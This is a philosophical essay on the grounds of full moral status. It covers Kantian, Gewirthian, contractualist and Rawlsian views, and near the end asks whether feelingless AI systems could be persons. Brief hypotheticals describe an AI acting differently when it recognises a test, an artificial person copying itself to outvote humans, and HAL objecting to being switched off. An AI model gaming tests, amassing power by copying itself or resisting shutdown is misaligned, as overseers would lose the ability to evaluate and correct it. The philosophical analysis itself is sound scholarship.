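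In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) restates an argument she first published in 1986, that every rational agent already accepts the value of humanity, by which Kant means our rational nature. Suppose a woman decides to save half her sandwich for tomorrow. Because she is rational, she can't decide this without taking it to be good. But a sandwich in a fridge isn't good in itself, so something else must make it good. Perhaps it is good because she will want it tomorrow. But people want many things that aren't worth having, so we can ask what makes this want a good one to satisfy. Korsgaard thinks these questions end only when we reach the woman's own power to give value to her ends by choosing them rationally. In earlier work, quoted in Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, she concludes that rational nature "must itself be something of unconditional value".

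So far the argument covers only the woman's own rational nature. Korsgaard extends it to everyone else by comparing it to voting. If the woman says she may vote because she is a citizen, she can't deny that her neighbour, who is also a citizen, may vote. Likewise, if she can make her ends worth pursuing because she has the power of rational choice, so can anyone else who has that power.

Korsgaard's readers have asked why the condition of something's value must itself be valuable. Illness is a condition of the value of medicine, since medicine would be useless if nobody fell ill, but that doesn't make illness valuable. Korsgaard now says she doesn't need this general principle. On her account, to value a person is to give value to what that person chooses or has an interest in. When the woman treats her lunch as worth saving just because it matters to her, she is already valuing herself.

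This seems a good reply, but it limits what the argument can prove. The woman has shown only that she counts her own interests as reasons. Consistency might then require her to count her colleague's interests as reasons too. Utilitarians ask for that, yet they think we may sacrifice one person for the greater good. The comparison with voting has the same limitation, because a vote must be counted but can still lose.

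Another difficulty is that people might stop asking what makes something valuable earlier than Korsgaard thinks. Stern and Watts (2019), in *Valuing humanity*, reconstruct her argument in terms of practical identities, the ways people identify themselves, such as being a nurse or a mother. A nurse has a reason to check on a patient because she values being a nurse. On this reconstruction, no such identity is valuable in itself, so the nurse must appeal to the value of her humanity. But a nurse may be satisfied that nursing is worthwhile and never ask what makes it so. The argument would then apply only to people who keep asking, though it was meant to apply to every rational agent.

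The nurse might also say that relieving a patient's pain is good whether or not anyone chooses to do it. If she is right, the patient's relief makes her action good, and her power of choice need not contribute. To rule this out, the argument has to assume that nothing is good independently of beings who value things. But if nothing is worth choosing until someone chooses it, it is hard to see what makes one choice more rational than another, or why a power to choose arbitrarily should be worth more than anything else. Even a sympathetic article, *Rational Nature as the Source of Value* (2011), admits that it isn't obvious what being the source of value means, or whether rational nature could be that source.

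Donald Regan, a legal philosopher and critic of Kantian ethics (not the Tom Regan who defended animal rights), raises a related doubt about himself. In *Why am I my brother's keeper?*, he asks "in a cool hour" whether he has some deep intrinsic worth that explains why it matters what happens to him. He doesn't find any, although he thinks much of what goes on in his life has value.

Korsgaard could reply that he is looking for the wrong thing. She once thought her argument showed that humanity has something like intrinsic value, but she now holds that valuing comes before value. The argument is about what we presuppose when we value anything, so we shouldn't expect to discover our worth by introspection, any more than a citizen discovers her right to vote that way. This answers the personal doubt fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the value we presuppose should be absolute.

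Stern and Watts think Korsgaard goes too far in giving humanity absolute value, but they also think her argument can't work unless she does. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that the argument is Kant's. Timmermann reads the relevant passage as a survey of candidates for an end that everyone must respect, and thinks Kant wisely avoids the view that persons are special because they confer value on what they choose. Theunissen, in *The Value of Humanity*, gives up the idea that humans have a special kind of value, arguing that they have value the same way everything else does, by being capable of being good for something or someone.

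Even if Korsgaard is right that we must all value rational nature wherever we find it, it doesn't follow that nobody may kill the woman to save five others. Each of the five has a rational nature too, so someone who valued rational nature might want to preserve as much of it as possible. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, agrees with Korsgaard that only an account like hers can explain why morality binds everyone, but treats which moral theory follows as a further question. To establish full moral status, Korsgaard has to show that valuing people in the required way means refusing to use them, even when using one would save several. The regress doesn't show this, because it concludes only that we must value rational nature and leaves open how we must value it.

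### Gewirth's argument, step by step

Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is more promising here because it ends with rights. It also starts from a weaker assumption, that the woman thinks saving her lunch is worth doing by her own standards, as a burglar thinks a burglary is. She need not think it is good from everyone's point of view.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains the argument in detail. We can put it in the woman's own voice:

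1. I am doing this for a purpose.
2. My purpose is good.
3. Freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me, because I need them to achieve any purpose.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
6. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
7. I have these rights because I am an agent with purposes.
8. All agents with purposes have these rights.

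Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour through informed and unforced choices. Well-being has three levels. Basic well-being includes life, health and food. "Nonsubtractive" well-being is whatever an agent needs to keep her abilities undiminished, so a colleague who steals her lunch damages it. "Additive" well-being is whatever she needs to increase her abilities, such as education and income.

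At step 6 the woman is still thinking only of herself, so Gewirth calls her claim prudential. It becomes a moral claim at step 8, when she extends it to everyone else. The argument tries to prove that every agent must accept, on pain of contradiction, that agents have rights, not that agents actually have them. Gewirth thinks this is enough, since we can't do better than act on what we are rationally required to accept.

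The rights belong to all "prospective purposive agents", including people who aren't acting now but whom we can expect to act later. The woman therefore keeps her rights when she falls asleep. Others must not interfere with her freedom and well-being, and they must help her secure them if she can't do so herself and they can help without giving up anything comparable.

Step 7 makes the rights equal. Suppose the woman said that she had rights only because she was clever. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a teaching handout, explains that she would then have to accept that she would have no rights if she weren't clever. That contradicts the first six steps, which require her to claim the rights as long as she has purposes, so she can't make the claim depend on anything else. Beyleveld, in *The moral status of the human embryo and fetus*, infers that no characteristic which only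 some agents have can give them additional or stronger rights.

Gewirth has a better answer than those we have seen so far to Arneson's question of why extra capacity should stop mattering above a threshold. He can say that capacity never mattered for its own sake. A colleague who reasons better than the woman has the same ground for claiming rights as she does, since both have purposes they can't pursue without freedom and well-being.

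### Zeke, Joan and two hikers

Critics have attacked several steps of the argument. Donald Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, concentrates on step 3. He imagines Zeke, whose only purpose is to worship the god Baal. Zeke may not value his life, even though he can't worship if he is dead. If Baal commands only that people worship him while they are alive, Zeke wants to worship for as long as he lives but has no wish to live longer in order to worship more.

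Zeke also doesn't have to value the freedom to choose among gods. If Baal cares only that certain bodies perform certain movements, Zeke might be happy to let the priests control him through electrodes in his brain, since this would be more reliable than his own will. At most, he has to value whatever freedom his worship requires.

Regan also gives a more ordinary example than Zeke the fanatic. Joan wants to be dead. She needs to be alive to act on that goal, but it doesn't follow that she must value being alive, even as a means, because if she weren't alive, she would already have what she wants.

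This matters greatly for full moral status, because we are most interested in protection against being killed. A raven's purposes may well be like Zeke's. It wants meat while it is alive, but it may not want to stay alive so that it can eat more meat. If so, an argument that starts from the raven's purposes gives the raven no reason to value its life.

*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (Bauhn 2024) defends Gewirth by appealing to prudence. A prudent agent identifies with the role of an agent in general, and so claims what agents in general need, not just what she needs for her present purposes. This is plausible for most of us, since we know our purposes change. The woman would be foolish to give up every freedom except the freedom to save her lunch. But it is harder to see why Zeke must be prudent in this sense. If he must, the argument starts from more than the fact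 that he acts for a purpose. Regan says his objection isn't just about monomaniacs, and that Gewirth could avoid it only by changing his premises, which would have serious drawbacks.

The step from needing something to having a right to it looks even weaker. The Pomona handout gives the proof. Suppose it is false that others ought not to interfere with the woman's freedom and well-being. Then they may interfere, so it is permissible that she not have these things. This contradicts step 4, which is that she must have them.

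The trouble is that "must" here seems to express a need, while "may" concerns what other people are allowed to do. Suppose two stranded hikers find a single bottle of water, and each will die without it. Each must have the water, in the sense that she can't achieve anything else without it. But each can think that the other would do nothing wrong by reaching the bottle first. She will try to stop the other, but needn't accuse her of anything.

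Beyleveld's version of the argument adds an intermediate step. The woman first accepts that she ought to pursue her own freedom and well-being, and then that others ought not to interfere with them. But a claim about what she ought to do doesn't obviously imply anything about what others ought to do. Even if one hiker ought to run for the bottle, it doesn't follow that the other ought to stand still.

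Gewirth would say that someone who refuses to claim rights must find it acceptable to be left without what she needs. There seems to be a position between claiming a right and finding the loss acceptable. The hiker doesn't find dying of thirst acceptable in the sense of being content with it, but she also doesn't think that anyone who takes the water wrongs her.

The move to "all agents" is valid, because if being an agent is sufficient for the woman's rights, it is sufficient for every agent's. But it is unclear what she is generalising. If step 6 means that others have a duty to leave her alone, then step 8 follows, but she may not have been forced to accept step 6. If step 6 means only that she needs others to leave her alone, then she has to accept that every other agent has the same need, but she can still ask why she should care about it.

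Even if every step of Gewirth's argument holds, it may not give the woman all the protection that full moral status involves. It would establish that she and each of the five people in danger have equal rights to life, but not yet whether someone may infringe one of these rights to protect the other five. Although a conclusion about rights is better than one that only requires us to value people, Gewirth still needs an account of how to weigh rights against one another.

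### Rights in proportion

Gewirth's argument so far covers only agents, but he doesn't deny all rights to everyone else. He applies a principle of proportionality, which Beyleveld and Pattinson quote and examine in *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action* (2000). If having a quality Q justifies having rights R, and Q comes in degrees in the respect that justifies R, then a being has R in proportion to how much Q it has.

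Gewirth uses this to give partial rights to young children, fetuses, people with severe mental disabilities and non-human animals, according to how closely they approach being agents. For example, suppose a being needs 80 units of the relevant capacities to be an agent in his sense. A being with 20 units has a quarter of an agent's rights, and a being with 60 has three quarters. The woman has 80 units and her brilliant colleague has 120, but they both have the same full rights.

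A formula that rises and then levels off is consistent, but it is hard to find one reason that explains both halves. Gewirth explains the level part by saying that the rights depend on being an agent, meaning that one has purposes and acts for them, and that the colleague isn't an agent to a greater degree than the woman. But if being an agent doesn't come in degrees, a being with 20 units lacks that property entirely, rather than having a quarter of it. The principle applies only to qualities that vary in the relevant respect, and Gewirth's own case for equality suggests that being an agent doesn't vary in that respect.

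Beyleveld and Pattinson similarly object that the principle holds only if the amount of Q that is sufficient for having R in full is not also necessary for having R at all. Someone who works half the hours may be due half the pay, but someone who pays half the train fare has no claim to half a seat. They also deny that the exact numbers follow, even when this condition is met. We can infer only that the rights depend on the quality in some way. If the rights rose with the square of capacity, for example, the being with 20 units would have a sixteenth of an agent's rights.

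On one interpretation, Gewirth's rights can be waived, like a claim to a seat on a train. An agent claims freedom and well-being as means to her purposes, whatever these may be, so she must be able to waive her rights when this suits her, for example by letting a colleague eat her lunch. Only an agent can freely waive a right, so a being that falls short of agency can't have rights of this kind.

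Gewirth could reply that these beings have similar protections that they can't waive. Beyleveld and Pattinson answer that this would be a different kind of protection, and that a principle about amounts can't turn one kind into another. This seems right as a criticism of the derivation, since Gewirth wanted the protections to follow from what every agent must accept, and nothing in steps 1 to 8 commits the woman to them. Someone might still have independent reasons to give them to children or ravens.

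*Challenging the principle of proportionality* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, distinguishes two readings of what it means to approach agency. The first concerns how much a being has of the physical constitution it would need to be an agent, and the second concerns only its actual mental capacities. The article finds the first reading far more problematic. On the second, a fetus's level of development makes no difference to its rights before at least the 20th week of pregnancy. The article suggests that this argument might extend, with caution, to more developed fetuses.

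The mental reading strongly favours the raven, which already has some of the abilities that count, including memory and desires. On that reading, a ten-week fetus gains nothing by growing more of the body it will later need for agency. The physical reading might favour the fetus, since it is developing a human brain.

### Partly an agent or possibly an agent

Beyleveld and Pattinson think Gewirth was right to give proportional protection to beings that seem to be partial agents, but for the wrong reason. They think we owe duties to these beings because they might be full agents.

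They start with the problem of other minds. The woman knows directly that she is an agent, but she can judge whether anyone else is only by their behaviour. Her colleague might in theory be a programmed automaton with no mind. If she wrongly treats the colleague as an agent, she restricts her own freedom unnecessarily, but if she makes the opposite mistake, she denies an agent all of its rights. The principle that agents have rights binds her absolutely, so she must not risk violating it when she can avoid doing so. When a being behaves in every way like an agent, she must therefore assign a probability of 1 to its being an agent.

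On this argument, if HAL displays everything we would expect of an agent, it has full moral status for practical purposes, and doubts about whether it has a mind don't reduce that status. But treating a mindless machine as an agent can do harm. Suppose the firefighter can save either HAL or the woman. If both have a probability of 1 of being agents, the argument gives no reason to save the woman rather than HAL, and if HAL has no mind, a real agent may die to save an automaton.

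When a being displays only some of the signs of agency, Beyleveld and Pattinson assign it a probability of being an agent, between 0 and 1, in proportion to the signs it displays. The strength of our duties to it varies with this probability. These duties are paternalistic, because we can't ask the being whether it wants to waive its rights.

Suppose a raven displays 30 percent of what we would expect from a full agent, and a farmer is thinking of shooting a flock of ten. Suppose also that the ravens are alike, so that either all of them are full agents or none of them is. The two views then describe the farmer's decision quite differently:

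| | Each raven is partly an agent | Each raven is possibly an agent |
|---|---|---|
| One raven's rights | 30 percent of an agent's rights | A 30 percent chance of full rights and a 70 percent chance of none |
| Shooting all ten | As bad as violating the rights of three agents | A violation of ten agents' full rights, or of nobody's |
| If we learned that ravens can't choose their purposes | No change | No rights and no duties of this kind |

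The average is the same in both cases, because a 30 percent chance of ten violations has an expected value of three. So Beyleveld and Pattinson say that the two approaches shouldn't differ much in practice. But if ravens matter because they are partly agents, showing that they aren't full agents wouldn't reduce their moral status. If they matter only because they might be full agents, the same discovery would remove the whole basis of our duties to them. Beyleveld and Pattinson think that no observation could make us certain that ravens aren't full agents, but observations could surely make it very unlikely that they are.

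Inferring a 30 percent probability of agency from 30 percent of its signs also seems doubtful. A three-legged stool has three quarters of the legs of an ordinary chair, but that doesn't make it 75 percent likely to be a four-legged chair. Beyleveld and Pattinson argue that if a being is a full agent but shows only some of an agent's abilities, something must be preventing it from showing the rest, and the more it shows, the less far-fetched an explanation we need. That might justify taking a raven more seriously than a beetle. But the explanation for a healthy adult raven would still be pretty far-fetched, so the probability may be far below 30 percent.

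When the interests of two beings conflict, Beyleveld multiplies the probability that each is an agent by the severity of the harm it faces and by the probability that our action will cause that harm. Beyleveld's example is a pregnant woman who will die unless she has an abortion. The two possible harms are equally severe and equally certain, but we must take the probability that the woman is an agent to be 1, while the probability for the fetus is far below 1 at every stage. The woman's life therefore takes priority unless she chooses otherwise.

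The less probable agent can take priority if the harm it faces is much greater. Suppose death counts as 100 and a broken finger as 10, and whichever harm we choose is certain to happen. If the raven has a 30 percent chance of being an agent, killing it scores 30 and breaking the woman's finger scores 10, so we should break the finger. If the probability is only 1 percent, killing the raven scores 1, so we should kill it. Beyleveld admits that we may not be able to put objective numbers on all this.

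So the precautionary argument could give a raven substantial protection, but it doesn't support claim B. When a woman's life conflicts with a raven's, hers always comes first, and when the probability that the raven has full moral status is low enough, even her minor interests come before its life. In practice, the raven is treated much like a being of lesser moral status.

### Which agents the arguments reach

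We have been treating the raven as less than a full agent, although it plainly pursues goals. We did so because Gewirth and his followers define an agent as a being that voluntarily pursues purposes it has freely chosen. Beyleveld and Pattinson equate this with Kant's rational being with a will, and they list non-human animals among the marginal groups to which the main argument doesn't apply. So a defender of claim B can't simply quote Gewirth's conclusion that all agents have equal rights, because most animals aren't agents in his sense.

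Kant sets the standard at least as high. As Korsgaard reads him, he thinks that only beings capable of morality can be ends in themselves. She thinks humans differ from other animals because we can reflect on the grounds of our actions and decide whether those grounds are good enough. She accepts that animals are agents, because they move under the control of their own minds. Rational agency may give us more control, but she denies that it makes us better, or better off, than a creature to which its standards don't apply. Her claim in *Fellow Creatures* that animals are ends in themselves too depends on a separate argument about creatures that have a good of their own.

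A more interesting way to try to include the raven is to distinguish those who have to make the claim from those whom it covers. The raven can't claim rights, and nobody could accuse it of contradicting itself. But the woman does claim rights, and she has to say why she has them. If her reason is that she has purposes and can't achieve them without staying alive, the same is true of the raven. To be consistent, she would then have to grant it a right to life, even though it could never claim one.

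This is probably the best argument for claim B in this family, but the woman can reply that she has rights because she chooses her purposes and can assess her reasons for them. When she tried to base her rights on being clever, Gewirth could answer that she would have to claim them even if she weren't. He can't give that answer here, because if she couldn't choose or assess her purposes, she wouldn't be making claims or drawing conclusions at all, so there would be nothing she had to accept. She can therefore deny that the raven has her rights without contradicting herself. Arguments in this family work by showing that a denial would be contradictory, so they can't show that she must include the raven.

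Arruda, in *Agency, Personhood and the Metaethical Grounds of Moral Status*, argues that we need to explain why being an agent gives anyone moral rights, and that we can do so because "agent" is an evaluatively thick term, one that both describes and evaluates, as "brave" does. If so, calling a person an agent already implies something about how others should treat them. But the word may not have the same implication for a raven or a car's navigation system. We would then have to find out which kinds of agent deserve the evaluation, which is the question Gewirth hoped to avoid.

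An agent that can choose its purposes and understand claims has a much stronger case, whether it is a human or a machine. But Gewirth must still show why the agent's needs give others duties to it. Some philosophers think he can't do this by starting with a single agent and its purposes. They think we should start instead with two agents, one of whom makes a demand of the other.

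## Arguments from authority, accountability and cooperation

Several philosophers think full moral status belongs to beings that can make demands with authority, and most of them add that such beings must also be able to answer the demands of others. Suppose a woman sees a colleague reach for her lunch in the office fridge and tells him to leave it alone. She could point out that she will be hungry tomorrow, but she doesn't need to. The lunch is hers, so he should leave it because she says so. A raven can drive a rival away from its meat, but it can't forbid the rival to take it.

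### A say over one's own life

Writing about abortion in 1984, Warren Quinn described morality as "a nexus of independent spheres of authority to permit, forbid, and require" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought that anyone with the capacity to will, his term for autonomy, has such a sphere and therefore has what he called rights of respect.

A surgeon may operate on a woman if she agrees but not if she refuses, even if the operation would do her just as much good either way. Now suppose the surgeon could save five patients by killing her for her organs. Five lives count for more than hers when we add up the good done, but she still decides what happens to her organs, because needing them doesn't give the patients authority over them. So Quinn's view gives her full moral status, not just a heavier weight in the total. It also makes people equal, since a colleague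 who plans his life better than she does has no more say over his body than she has over hers.

But authority can have limits. A government can buy someone's land for a railway without the owner's consent, and a person who thinks five lives matter more than one refusal will say that the woman's authority over her own life is limited in a similar way. Quinn's account clarifies what full moral status would be, but we need a further argument to show that the woman's authority is so hard to override.

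A raven struggling in a net doesn't want to be there, which is a reason to let it go. But nothing the raven does could make caging it acceptable, in the way that a woman's signature on a consent form makes it acceptable to operate on her. Quinn took the capacity to will to be sufficient for the authority to permit and forbid. If full status consists in that authority, the raven lacks it. The raven might still have strong protection on some other basis, but not because it pursues goals.

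### Demands and answers

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall contrasts two ways of getting someone to stop standing on your foot. You can tell him that it hurts, which gives him a reason to move but also gives a bystander a reason to push him off. Or you can demand that he move. That demand is addressed to him, and it presupposes that you have the authority to make it and that he must answer to you if he ignores it. Darwall argues that you also treat him as someone who can recognise a legitimate demand and freely act on it, and so as someone with the authority to make demands on you. On this view, the dignity of persons includes an equal standing to make claims and hold one another accountable. Buchanan's account of persons, discussed with the threshold views, is similar.

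Equal consideration of interests only requires people to count the woman's interests. If she can also hold them accountable, they have to justify to her what they do with the result. Still, they might think they could justify killing her to save five others. Darwall explains who may make demands, but we also need to know which demands are legitimate, and he turns to contractualism for help with that.

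A person can also give orders without accepting that others may give him orders in return. A slave owner has to assume that his slaves understand him, but not that they are his equals. Darwall can reply that such a man is only threatening people, and that he would have to recognise their authority if he wanted to hold them to a legitimate demand. This seems right, but then the argument does not work against someone content to use threats.

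Darwall's account leaves out beings that can't recognise a demand as legitimate. We can frighten a raven away from our food, but we can't hold it responsible for taking it. Other people can make demands on the raven's behalf, as a guardian does for a child, but knowing that the raven is an agent isn't enough to work out what they may demand for it.

Some animals may be less clearly excluded. *Moral agency in other animals* (2006) argues that moral agency comes in degrees and doesn't require mastery of moral principles, and that many animals therefore have some moral agency and limited obligations. But it claims only that moral agency is sufficient for "significant" moral status, which may be less than full status. And if an animal can answer for itself only to a limited degree, we might expect it to have only limited authority over others.

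### Agreements

Contractualists try to derive morality, including full moral status, from an agreement that rational agents would make under suitable conditions. Each agent would accept limits on how they treat the others if the others accepted the same limits. The parties would end up as equals because anyone offered a lower status than the rest could refuse to join.

It is less clear that they would all be protected from being sacrificed. Suppose six people have to choose a rule for an emergency in which killing one of them would save the other five, and none of them knows who the one would be. Each has a five in six chance of surviving if the rule allows the killing and a one in six chance if it doesn't, so people who only wanted to survive would allow it. They would be equals, but none of them would have the protection that full moral status is supposed to give.

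Contractualists who follow T. M. Scanlon ask instead which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and they usually compare one person's complaint with another's without adding complaints together. This stops a small pleasure for thousands of people from outweighing the woman's life. But in the emergency, each of the five has a life at stake too. To protect the one, a contractualist has to explain why her complaint about being killed is stronger than each of their complaints about being left to die. Quinn's idea of authority might explain this, but then authority would provide much of the justification that the agreement was meant to provide.

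A raven can't keep an agreement, so it isn't a party to one. A person who loved ravens might refuse to sign unless the other parties promised to leave the ravens alone. It is disputed whether such a promise would give anyone a reason to protect the ravens for their own sake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about similar arguments for protecting the parties' children.

Margaret Gilbert thinks that if the rights that go with full moral status include the authority to demand that others respect them, they must rest on an actual joint commitment, not a hypothetical agreement. Suppose the woman and her colleague agree not to touch each other's lunches. They are then jointly committed, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. If he takes her lunch, she can demand it back as a party to the commitment.

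Gilbert's account explains well why one person can have the standing to make demands of another, but a joint commitment protects the parties only as much as they decide it should. Two people could jointly commit to killing each other only when it would save at least two lives. They would have rights against each other, but weaker ones than full moral status requires. Their commitment would also give strangers no reason to spare either of them, whereas full moral status is supposed to give every moral agent a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Gilbert's view may exclude people who could make joint commitments but haven't. If the parties can also give rights to outsiders, those rights could extend to every animal. Gilbert's approach could cover everyone able to make a joint commitment if it appealed to hypothetical commitments, but it would then be much closer to contractualism.

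Elizabeth Anderson requires less than an agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a being can have rights only against moral agents with whom it can reach some mutual accommodation. A rat can't reach one with most humans, though it might with people who love rats, so it has no right against most humans not to be killed. A raven might have rights against a farmer it had learned to live alongside but not against the farmer next door. This is a sensible way to think about living with animals, but rights that hold only against some moral agents don't amount to full moral status.

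### Rawls's two moral powers

Rawls gives a fuller account of who can cooperate as an equal. In *A Theory of Justice*, he argues that a certain minimum of moral personality is enough for equal justice. Later, in *Political Liberalism*, he says this minimum is necessary and sufficient for being "a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice". That passage is central to *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026).

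Moral personality consists of two powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act because of them rather than merely in line with them. A woman uses it when she takes only her share of the office biscuits though nobody is watching. The other is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, that is, a view of what is worthwhile in life. She uses this when she decides to work less and see more of her friends.

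Cooperation among equals requires both powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. An agent with only a sense of justice would keep to fair terms but have no aims of its own to advance by cooperating. If it had only a conception of the good, it would have aims but wouldn't recognise that other people's claims limit what it may do to achieve them.

Rawls thinks that people with both powers are entitled to make claims on their society without showing that meeting those claims would serve a greater good. He also denies that wanting something more intensely strengthens a person's claim to it. In his view, citizens receive fair shares of rights, opportunities, income and other things that are useful whatever one's aims, and they adjust their aims to what they can fairly expect. Citizens who propose terms of cooperation must think that the others, as free and equal people, could reasonably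 accept those terms. It would be hard to tell the woman that she could reasonably accept terms that let others sacrifice her whenever they gained more than she lost.

Ravens have neither power to the required degree. Rawls thinks people owe animals compassion and humanity, but he puts animals outside the sphere of justice.

### Persons that feel nothing

The definition doesn't mention feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could therefore have both powers, and so be a person, even if it had no experiences. They say that an artificial person would have the same moral status as us. This goes well beyond the earlier arguments about desire and welfare, which supported at most some moral status for a machine without feelings.

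The argument begins with the sense of justice. This involves understanding principles of justice, which means knowing what they require and roughly why, and applying them, for example by telling whether a new law would violate a group's basic liberties. Neither ability seems to require any particular experience.

Acting *from* justice is harder, because it seems to involve the right kind of motive. Rawls cares about the motive because he worries that people who comply only for strategic reasons will stop when the balance of power changes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that what matters is therefore a robust commitment, and that training or other safeguards could make a machine without feelings keep to the rules even when breaking them would be to its advantage. We could test for this commitment by, for instance, simulating a series of votes, with the machine sometimes in the majority and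 sometimes in the minority, and checking whether it defended the same rights each time. They acknowledge that a machine might behave differently if it recognised the test, but we can't run such experiments on human citizens at all.

Reliability doesn't seem quite enough. A man might be so frightened of confrontation that he would never take anyone's lunch, whatever the circumstances. He complies robustly, but not out of a sense of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar partly answer this by pointing out that researchers can sometimes alter a model's internal representations and see which ones caused its conclusion. This might show whether principles of justice were guiding the model. But it also suggests that we sometimes need to look inside a system, whereas elsewhere they say we can reasonably attribute the two powers from behaviour alone.

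For the other power, they give the example of an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether it makes her happy. Her conception of the good isn't about her feelings. A machine might likewise aim to learn as much as it can, or to help people in need, and revise these aims over time. But the artist is conscious, so her case shows only that one's aims needn't be *about* experience. An objector can still say that a machine has no good of its own, just as a spreadsheet is no better off when it calculates a profit than when it calculates a loss.

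Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that many theories of welfare don't require feelings, and that Rawls can't favour one contested theory over another. They also think the objection misses what Rawls cares about. In his view, citizens are free because they can set and revise their own aims and take responsibility for them, not because they have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. If an agent can do this, it would be paternalistic to tell it that its aims can't be its own good.

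Their most forceful argument concerns the results of cooperation. Suppose machines with both powers have worked alongside people for years, kept scrupulously to the principles of justice, and helped to produce a surplus. The humans then refuse to give the machines any of it because the machines have no experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that feelings would have added nothing relevant to the machines' part in the work.

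This is persuasive as a claim about cooperation. But people who think feelings matter can accept that feelings don't make anyone a better partner, and still say there is no reason to give a machine a share for its own sake if nothing can matter to it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that a machine devoted to research could spend its income on computing power. So it could use a share, but a company could too, and few people think a company has full moral status.

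Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that any current AI system has the two powers. They think language models can already explain theories of justice at a graduate level and reason well about new cases, but are "deeply inconstant" and don't reliably act wisely on this understanding. The powers also belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life, so a system that runs for a few minutes is a poor candidate. They doubt that a language model could ever qualify without further machinery to provide memory, lasting commitments and stable dispositions, and they think the machinery in current AI agents isn't enough. Agents can work on particular tasks for longer and longer, but that is different from pursuing a conception of the good over a lifetime. If artificial persons ever exist, it will probably be because developers deliberately built the two powers into them.

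### Equal persons, different treatment

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe four ways to respond to the possibility of artificial persons:

- Revise Rawls's conception of the person by adding that persons must be sentient.
- Reject it in favour of a conception that takes a stand on disputed questions about the mind.
- Extend it, giving artificial persons the same package of rights and duties as humans.
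- Rethink what persons owe one another in a society that contains such different kinds of them.

They argue against revising it to require sentience. Even if all citizens agreed that persons must be sentient, they would still disagree about which machines were. It is also unclear how much sentience to require. If any amount is enough, a machine with both powers but no feelings would have no more political standing than a chair, yet an upgrade that made it as sentient as a shrimp and changed nothing else would make it a full citizen. If human levels of feeling are required, a machine with both powers and the feelings of a dolphin would have no political claims at all. If rights rise with sentience, a human with unusually faint emotions would have fewer rights than other people.

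The point about faint emotions seems decisive against letting rights rise with sentience. The shrimp example is weaker, because a small addition can make a large difference, as the last digit does when someone dials a phone number. Someone who wants to revise Rawls's conception could say that the machine's sophisticated powers ground its high status, but only once there is someone there to have them. They could also give the machine some lesser status before the upgrade, so that it never had the same moral status as a chair.

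Rejecting Rawls's conception avoids these problems, and Lazar briefly defended this option in 2023. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar now object that it would impose a controversial theory of the mind on citizens who could reasonably reject that theory. They tentatively prefer the last option, because simply extending human rights to artificial persons would ignore how different their lives would be from human lives.

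An artificial person might copy itself, merge with its copies, or return from a backup. If each copy had a vote, an artificial person in a town with 1,000 human voters could outvote them all by making 1,001 copies of itself the night before an election. An artificial person might also lose very little if a technician deleted it and restored it perfectly an hour later, whereas nobody can restore a human who has been killed. So the same claim not to be destroyed for other people's benefit might rule out different acts for artificial people than for humans.

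A deeper difference is that an artificial person that could live indefinitely and copy itself easily might need others much less. Rawls assumes that people are roughly equal in power, can all be attacked, and have to share moderately scarce resources, which gives them reason to cooperate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that we may need new principles of justice, and perhaps separate constitutions for humans and artificial persons. But they insist that artificial persons can still make claims, and that these differences affect only what they can claim.

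Different treatment can be compatible with equal status. A diabetic has a claim to insulin that other people don't have, and nobody thinks this gives her a higher status. But treatment described as "different" can also imply a lower status. If the new principles let people sacrifice an artificial person for a total benefit that would never justify sacrificing a human, then artificial persons wouldn't have full moral status, whatever their constitution said.

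### Moral agents that nobody could wrong

Other philosophers imagine a similar machine and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a being could act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without any conscious experience. For instance, someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything about it. If such capacities are enough for moral agency, a machine without consciousness could be morally responsible for its actions.

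But in the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler also argues that this machine could wrong us although we couldn't wrong it. We could restrict it, deceive it or refuse it a job without violating any right of its own. It would have to sacrifice itself to protect a human from a minor violation of their rights, unless other human interests were at stake. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that a machine with much the same abilities would be our equal.

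Semler assumes without argument that moral status requires consciousness, but notes that if this is false, a machine might still have a different status from ours. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) offer a reason for the assumption. They suggest that a being has moral status only if it can register, through conscious experience, that its interests have been advanced or set back. Emotionless Vulcans could do this, since they would be aware that their plans had failed. A machine that experienced nothing could not, even if it weighed moral principles across many new situations, so it might be a moral agent in a limited sense and still have no moral status. Formosa and colleagues say that this proposal needs much more defence, and that they are exploring the idea of moral agency without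 consciousness, not endorsing it.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders claimed that a moral agent without moral status is "utterly unrealistic", because nothing could affect it. This isn't a strong argument, since a thing can be affected without being wronged, as a phone is when someone drops it.

A Kantian would give a better reply. As Semler recognises, many Kantians think that being a moral agent and having moral status are inseparable. Suppose HAL promises to guard the woman's lunch, and in return she promises not to switch it off. HAL keeps its promise, but she reaches for the switch anyway. HAL can then ask why the agreement bound only one of them. She would have held HAL to account if it had broken its word, so it seems unfair for her to ignore the question.

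But if HAL experiences nothing, people will disagree about whether there is anyone for her to be unfair to, depending on whether they think exchanging promises is enough for moral status or that status requires experience. The example illustrates this disagreement but can't settle it. It does reveal a drawback of Semler's position, since we would be holding HAL to standards that gave it no claims on us in return.

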